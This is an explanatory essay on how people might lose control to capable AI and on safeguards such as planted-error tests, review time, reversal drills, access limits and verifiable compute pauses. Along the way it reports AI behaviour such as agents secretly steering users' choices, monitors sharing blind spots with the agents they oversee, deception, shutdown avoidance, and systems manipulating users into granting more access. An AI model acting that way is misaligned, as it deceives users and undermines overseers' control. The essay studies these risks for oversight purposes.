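Software already outperforms people at many tasks without taking power from them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives this as the main counterargument to the idea that people will hand over most decisions to AI and so lose control of the future. For example, a route planner picks better routes than a driver would, but the driver still chooses the destination.

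As with lost skills, this reply works only where people can recognise a bad result. The owner of an AI-run company may be unable to tell whether a different strategy would have served them better. AI Impacts quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell which applicants are honest. If every applicant were obedient, the child could hire any of them but still wouldn't know enough to give sensible instructions. A patient manager could explain the choices in simple terms, so the child's control would depend on how much time the manager could spend explaining.

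In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that AI far more capable than people would absorb power instead of granting it to them. Meaningful control would require people to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre thinks people couldn't keep such control over even a perfectly loyal system, because it would think too fast and in too much depth for them to follow. Anthropic's Jack Clark summarised the paper in *Import AI 435* (2025) as warning that even if people survived the arrival of such systems, they would have unintentionally disempowered themselves.

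Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company, so that a year at the company feels like about a week. If the executive spends an hour on a question, the staff wait 50 hours for the answer. Loyal staff who wanted the company to succeed would therefore ask fewer questions and word each one so that it needed only a yes or no. The executive would still formally be in charge, but the staff would control the agenda.

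A slow executive may still have power, though. Boards meet only a few times a year, yet they can set a company's direction. The executive could forbid certain actions, require approval for any merger, and tell everyone to wait for an answer, and an obedient staff would wait. But these rules would go out of date quickly, because the executive has only a week to learn about each year of changes. Waiting would also put the company at a disadvantage if a rival's staff didn't wait.

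Speed is therefore most dangerous when combined with competition. An obedient AI system could slow down until people understood what it was doing, but if the company using it has a rival, every hour people spend thinking puts the company further behind, as in the two-firm example. Aguirre also lists competitive races among the pressures that undermine control. He accepts that people might be able to keep control of superhuman AI if developers built it very carefully, with mathematically verified safeguards, and expanded its abilities gradually.

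### Is the change slow enough to manage?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have decades to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing applications and from adopting those applications, which is much slower. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and comply with regulations before a new ability changes the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

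AI adoption is already fast in some places. AI went from writing a small share of Anthropic's code to most of it in little more than a year, so the companies that build AI may change much sooner than hospitals or courts. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement might cause. He also argued that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

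Slow change doesn't guarantee that people keep control, either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two researchers, points out that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, so evidence that AI spreads slowly bears more on when that loss would happen than on whether it would. Extra time helps only if institutions use it while people can still influence them.

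Current employment figures can't settle the matter. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. This is good evidence that mass unemployment had not begun. But Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

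The early stages might also look good for many workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents working alone. Someone on such a team may earn more than before, even if the team replaces several people elsewhere.

Labour's share of national income is a more direct measure of how much the economy depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. Their figure includes part of self-employed people's earnings. Employees' pay and benefits alone have fallen from about 58% of US income in 1970 to about half in 2026. Most of this substantial decline happened before companies had useful AI agents, and economists also attribute it to trade, weaker unions and older kinds of automation.

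If the share kept falling at its average rate since 1970, about one percentage point every seven years, it would take roughly 350 years to reach zero. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this trend, but the figures so far don't show a clear break. A sharp fall over several years, especially in industries that adopted AI early, would be much better evidence for their argument.

Governments still depend heavily on taxing people's earnings. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income tax and payroll tax brought in about 84% of US federal revenue, while corporate income tax brought in about 11%. Some of the individual income tax came from investments, so the share from work was lower than 84%, but still well above half. A government that relies on this revenue has a strong reason to keep its citizens employed.

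The same taxes give employers a reason to replace people. An American worker on $100,000 a year and their employer together pay $15,300 in payroll tax, while an AI system doing the same job incurs none. *Position* proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax would make up some of the lost revenue and reduce the advantage of replacing people. But it would also make the state's budget depend more on AI, which is the danger in the comparison with oil states.

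### Could voters insist on costly checks?

Voters have forced competing firms to accept expensive rules before. In the early twentieth century, American states hesitated to ban child labour because factories could move to a state that allowed it. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restricted it nationally, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1941. In the two-firm example, such a law would bind both firms, so neither would lose customers to the other by obeying it. But AI companies compete across borders, and no government can bind all of them.

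Pensioners are evidence against the claim that political influence depends on work. Most have stopped working, and many pay little tax, yet they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. This suggests votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners also have allies among the workers who support them financially, since most workers hope to retire one day. If almost nobody worked, voters would have to rely on the election rules and on whoever ran the police and the army to respect the result.

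In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out most of the ways people might resist. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do long before it happens. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who believe AI will make them powerless may likewise organise while employers still need them.

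The criticism is fair, and the petition that more than a thousand AI company employees signed in July 2026 is a modest example of such a reaction. But resistance could also make competition worse, for example if people in one country persuaded their government to race harder against another. Jedlička claims only that steady decline is one of several possible futures, not that conflict would end well.

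Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Voters who delegate much to AI could therefore still be in control if reversing that decision required only sacrifices they were willing to make.

Davidson thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. Waiting makes sense if people keep their bargaining power until the problem becomes obvious. But if governments and firms stop needing people's work before most voters see any harm, voters will have less power to act by the time they understand the problem better.

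## What would keep practical control with people, and how could it be tested?

People keep practical control of a decision if they can find out what is wrong with a proposal, have time to do so, know enough to judge it, and can stop it. Most proposed safeguards protect one of these four conditions. Nearly all of these safeguards could become formalities, so each needs a test that an organisation could fail.

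Moon and Boudreaux, whose mathematical model tracks who can settle a group's decisions, recommend that researchers evaluate how AI systems affect human decision-making and that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields. They also recommend that organisations monitor the make-up of decision-making groups over time and assess whether they could hand decisions back to people.

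### Information from outside the planning system

The vice-president in the data-centre case can't learn about missing options from a file written by the system that left them out. The easiest remedy is for people to write down some options before seeing the system's. Boudreaux told RAND about doing this before asking a model anything, for fear of accepting whatever it offers. A company could have its head of research record a few candidate designs before seeing the shortlist. This takes a few hours, but it becomes a formality if the head of research asks another AI system for the designs.

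A stronger and more expensive version is an independent adviser with its own access to the experiment logs, reporting directly to the board. The board could judge this adviser by how often it finds a serious option that the planning system left out. An AI adviser may not find many, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they oversee. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two ways of helping people check an AI, including making them consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers, and concluded that it is difficult to assist people who know the AI is usually right. The study used a version of GPT-4, so newer assistants may do better.

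RAND's proposed agency evaluations would measure how an AI system affects its users. In a simple version, two similar groups would face the same decision, but one would get an AI-written shortlist that omits a good option. The evaluators would count how many people in each group found that option. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Working out how much the agent influenced them would also require knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway. Such an evaluation becomes a formality if a developer runs it only once, before release, on a task unlike the ones customers use the system for.

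Tracking over time partly solves that problem, if organisations track the right thing. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5, based on signs such as deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. These signs don't show whether people still read the plans, so a company whose AI systems were perfectly honest could stay at level 0 even if nobody there had read one in years.

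### Planting errors on purpose

The share of AI recommendations that people overrule is easy to track, but a low share can mean either that the AI gives good advice or that the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations a month and overrule two. In the first office, the AI made two errors and the reviewers caught both. In the second, the AI made 20 errors and the reviewers missed 18.

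Planted errors can distinguish them. Someone outside the review team hides 20 known errors among 1,000 recommendations awaiting approval, keeps a list, and cancels any that the reviewers approve. If the reviewers catch 3, their detection rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 38%. This is enough to conclude that they miss most planted errors, but not to tell whether they catch one in 30 or one in three. Catching 15 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 9% to 24%. Even catching all 20 would only show that the true rate is probably above 83%.

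The result also helps to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If the same reviewers caught 6 real errors, a 15% detection rate implies about 40 in total, of which they missed 34. Given the wide interval, the total could be from 16 to nearly 190. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is probably too generous, because planted errors include only the kinds that someone has already thought of.

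Airports have long done something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners who caught more of the images also did better in covert tests, when people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But they caught projected items more often than real ones, so their scores overstated how well they detected real threats. The scores also rose over four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

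Each screener had to see about 100 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the same formula, the share would be only about 32% with 20 images. Twenty planted errors can therefore expose a weak office, but a manager shouldn't use them to rank the people in it.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work and report how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. The closest test is the experiment in which hired testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, though those testers weren't a company's own safety staff. The external auditors that six companies agreed to appoint under the White House accord could run such tests, because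 their job is to assess whether controls work.

A company that approves three frontier training plans a year has too few to hide 20 test errors in them. It could instead plant flaws in plans for smaller runs, or give the vice-president altered versions of old plans with a realistic deadline. The test should also record what happens after someone spots a flaw, because a manager who notices it but signs anyway has the same effect on the outcome as one who never noticed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that reviewers need authority and protection within the organisation as well as expertise, time and evidence.

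### Can checking make decisions worse?

When an AI system is more accurate than the people checking it, their corrections may do more harm than good. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where the AI alone outperformed people alone.

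Suppose that in the planted-error example, 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers catch 3 of them but also overrule 2% of the 980 good ones, or about 20. If every mistake does equal harm, the organisation would do better without reviewers. Review helps overall only if approving a bad recommendation does more than 6.5 times as much harm as refusing a good one. If reviewers caught 16 of the 20 errors, that threshold would fall to about 1.2 times. A fair test therefore has to count wrongly refused recommendations as well as missed errors.

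The case for a check depends on how large the possible loss is and whether anyone could reverse it. Needlessly refusing a training run delays it by some weeks, and the company can approve it later. Approving a run that produces a dangerous model could do far more harm, especially if someone steals the weights. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues for oversight on the grounds that some mistakes are serious or irreversible. But if reviewers never catch a dangerous run, they only add delay and wrong refusals, however much is at stake.

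### Time to decide

American stock exchanges automatically give people time to think. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. The halt applies to everyone, so no trader falls behind by pausing. But a company that gives its vice-president an extra week to read a plan can fall behind its rivals, because nothing makes them pause too.

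Cutting review time is very tempting. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all that waiting would make the sessions about five times as fast.

Organisations can save time for the decisions that matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approving individual decisions only when the stakes are high, since people who have to approve everything start rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Companies can also choose AI systems that need less checking, but comparing accuracy alone can miss this difference. In a test described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability, a difference of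 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes to flag a problem, start reviewing it and fix it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. Flagging the behaviour sooner would have saved little time. A delay of hours can be far too long. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

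A surge of alarms could make these delays much longer. At Anthropic's reported pace of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks, although staff would presumably speed up in an emergency.

A compulsory waiting period is only a formality if reviewers don't open the file. A company could test whether extra time helps by planting errors in the files and varying how long reviewers get. If they catch no more errors in three days than in three hours, something other than time is limiting them.

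### Practice without AI, and reversal drills

Aviation regulators already require some practice without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. It also adopted a rule, with a 2019 deadline, requiring simulator training in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced that problem. People who approve AI-written plans could similarly plan some experiments and read some logs themselves. Employers may not pay for enough of this practice voluntarily, so regulators might have to require it.

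A reversal drill tests whether the practice is working. An organisation hands a function back to people for a fixed time and measures what fails. The company in the data-centre case could take its planning system off one small training run for two weeks and have researchers write the plan from the raw logs. Observers would note how long the researchers took to start, which records they couldn't interpret, which steps only one person understood, and how often someone turned to another AI system. The company should decide beforehand what counts as failure, such as having no workable plan after two weeks.

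North American grid operators have to run a related test every year to show that they could keep working if they lost their main control centre. They measure how long the transition takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. But the backup also relies on computers, so the test doesn't show whether people could manage without them. The yearly tests that American stock exchanges run with some of their members don't show this either, because they mostly move trading from one set of machines to another.

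In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff took back control by going to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The companies still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them.

An organisation could make a drill easy to pass by holding it in a quiet week or bringing back retired experts, so an outsider should choose the date. Even in an organisation that passes, if AI systems do ten times as much work as the people they replaced, those people could take over only a small part of it, so the drill should also test whether managers know which work to drop.

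### Limits on what an AI system can do

In their loss-of-control playbook, Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, recommend managing three things that developers can restrict without first settling how capable a model is: deployment context (where and for what purpose an organisation uses a system), affordances (what the system can reach) and permissions (what it may do). The company in the data-centre case would start by classifying AI research as a high-stakes context. It would then ask whether the planning system needs access to the software that starts training runs. If so, the company could let the system start small experiments but not large runs.

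These limits make the system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to weaken them. Future systems might also manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. A list of permissions no longer limits the system if managers approve every request to extend it. Even strict limits do little to prevent agenda control, since a system that is only allowed to read logs and write recommendations can still decide which options people see.

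Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs or weakening oversight of AI agents, and report any that an AI system makes anyway. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones.

RAND's minimum participation levels would work similarly for groups. In the earlier five-member committee with two AI members, the AI systems could win a majority vote with the support of one person. If every decision required at least two human votes, they would need the support of two. But this rule would also let any two of the three people block every decision, even by staying away. It would not help if the human members always voted as an AI adviser recommended.

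### A pause that others can verify

One company can stop its own training run, but stopping the whole field requires rivals to trust that everyone has stopped. Anthropic says a credible pause also requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies first report how they divide their computing power between research and customers, with independent auditors checking the reports. Otherwise a company could do forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on more capable models from 66% of its computing power to 20%. Dean and Larsen think a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If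 that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. It might also label research on more capable models as safety research.

Governments could go further and control the chips themselves. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and consider the first two feasible. Inspectors could switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify, and governments could halt production, since only a few companies make the essential parts. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), likewise expects chips to be continuously monitored on site or switched off until the technology for remote checks matures.

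Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Whether hidden sites matter depends on how much training a pause would forbid. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations per training run. The table shows how long hidden sites would take to reach them, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

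| Hidden H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A container of chips could exceed the lowest limit within a year, so inspectors probably couldn't enforce it against someone who already had hidden chips. The highest limit is much easier to enforce, but enforcement could still fail. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also expect better training methods to reduce the computing needed to reach dangerous capabilities, which would force governments to lower the limit over time.

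A group of more than two dozen researchers has proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips that can only run approved models. People could keep using existing AI but would give up the benefits of better models during the pause. Existing models could also keep writing plans and choosing options, so a pause alone would not give the vice-president more control over those decisions.

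All these designs need the United States and China to cooperate, but Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's idea as an extremely complex arms control process. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the two governments' existing AI talks to prepare verification measures, which wouldn't commit either side to a pause.

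Companies and inspectors could also rehearse stopping a training run. Inspectors would pick a run without warning, ask the company to halt it, and use power readings to confirm how long the chips took to go idle. The company could then resume from a saved copy, so it would lose little more than the few hours of computing time the rehearsal took.
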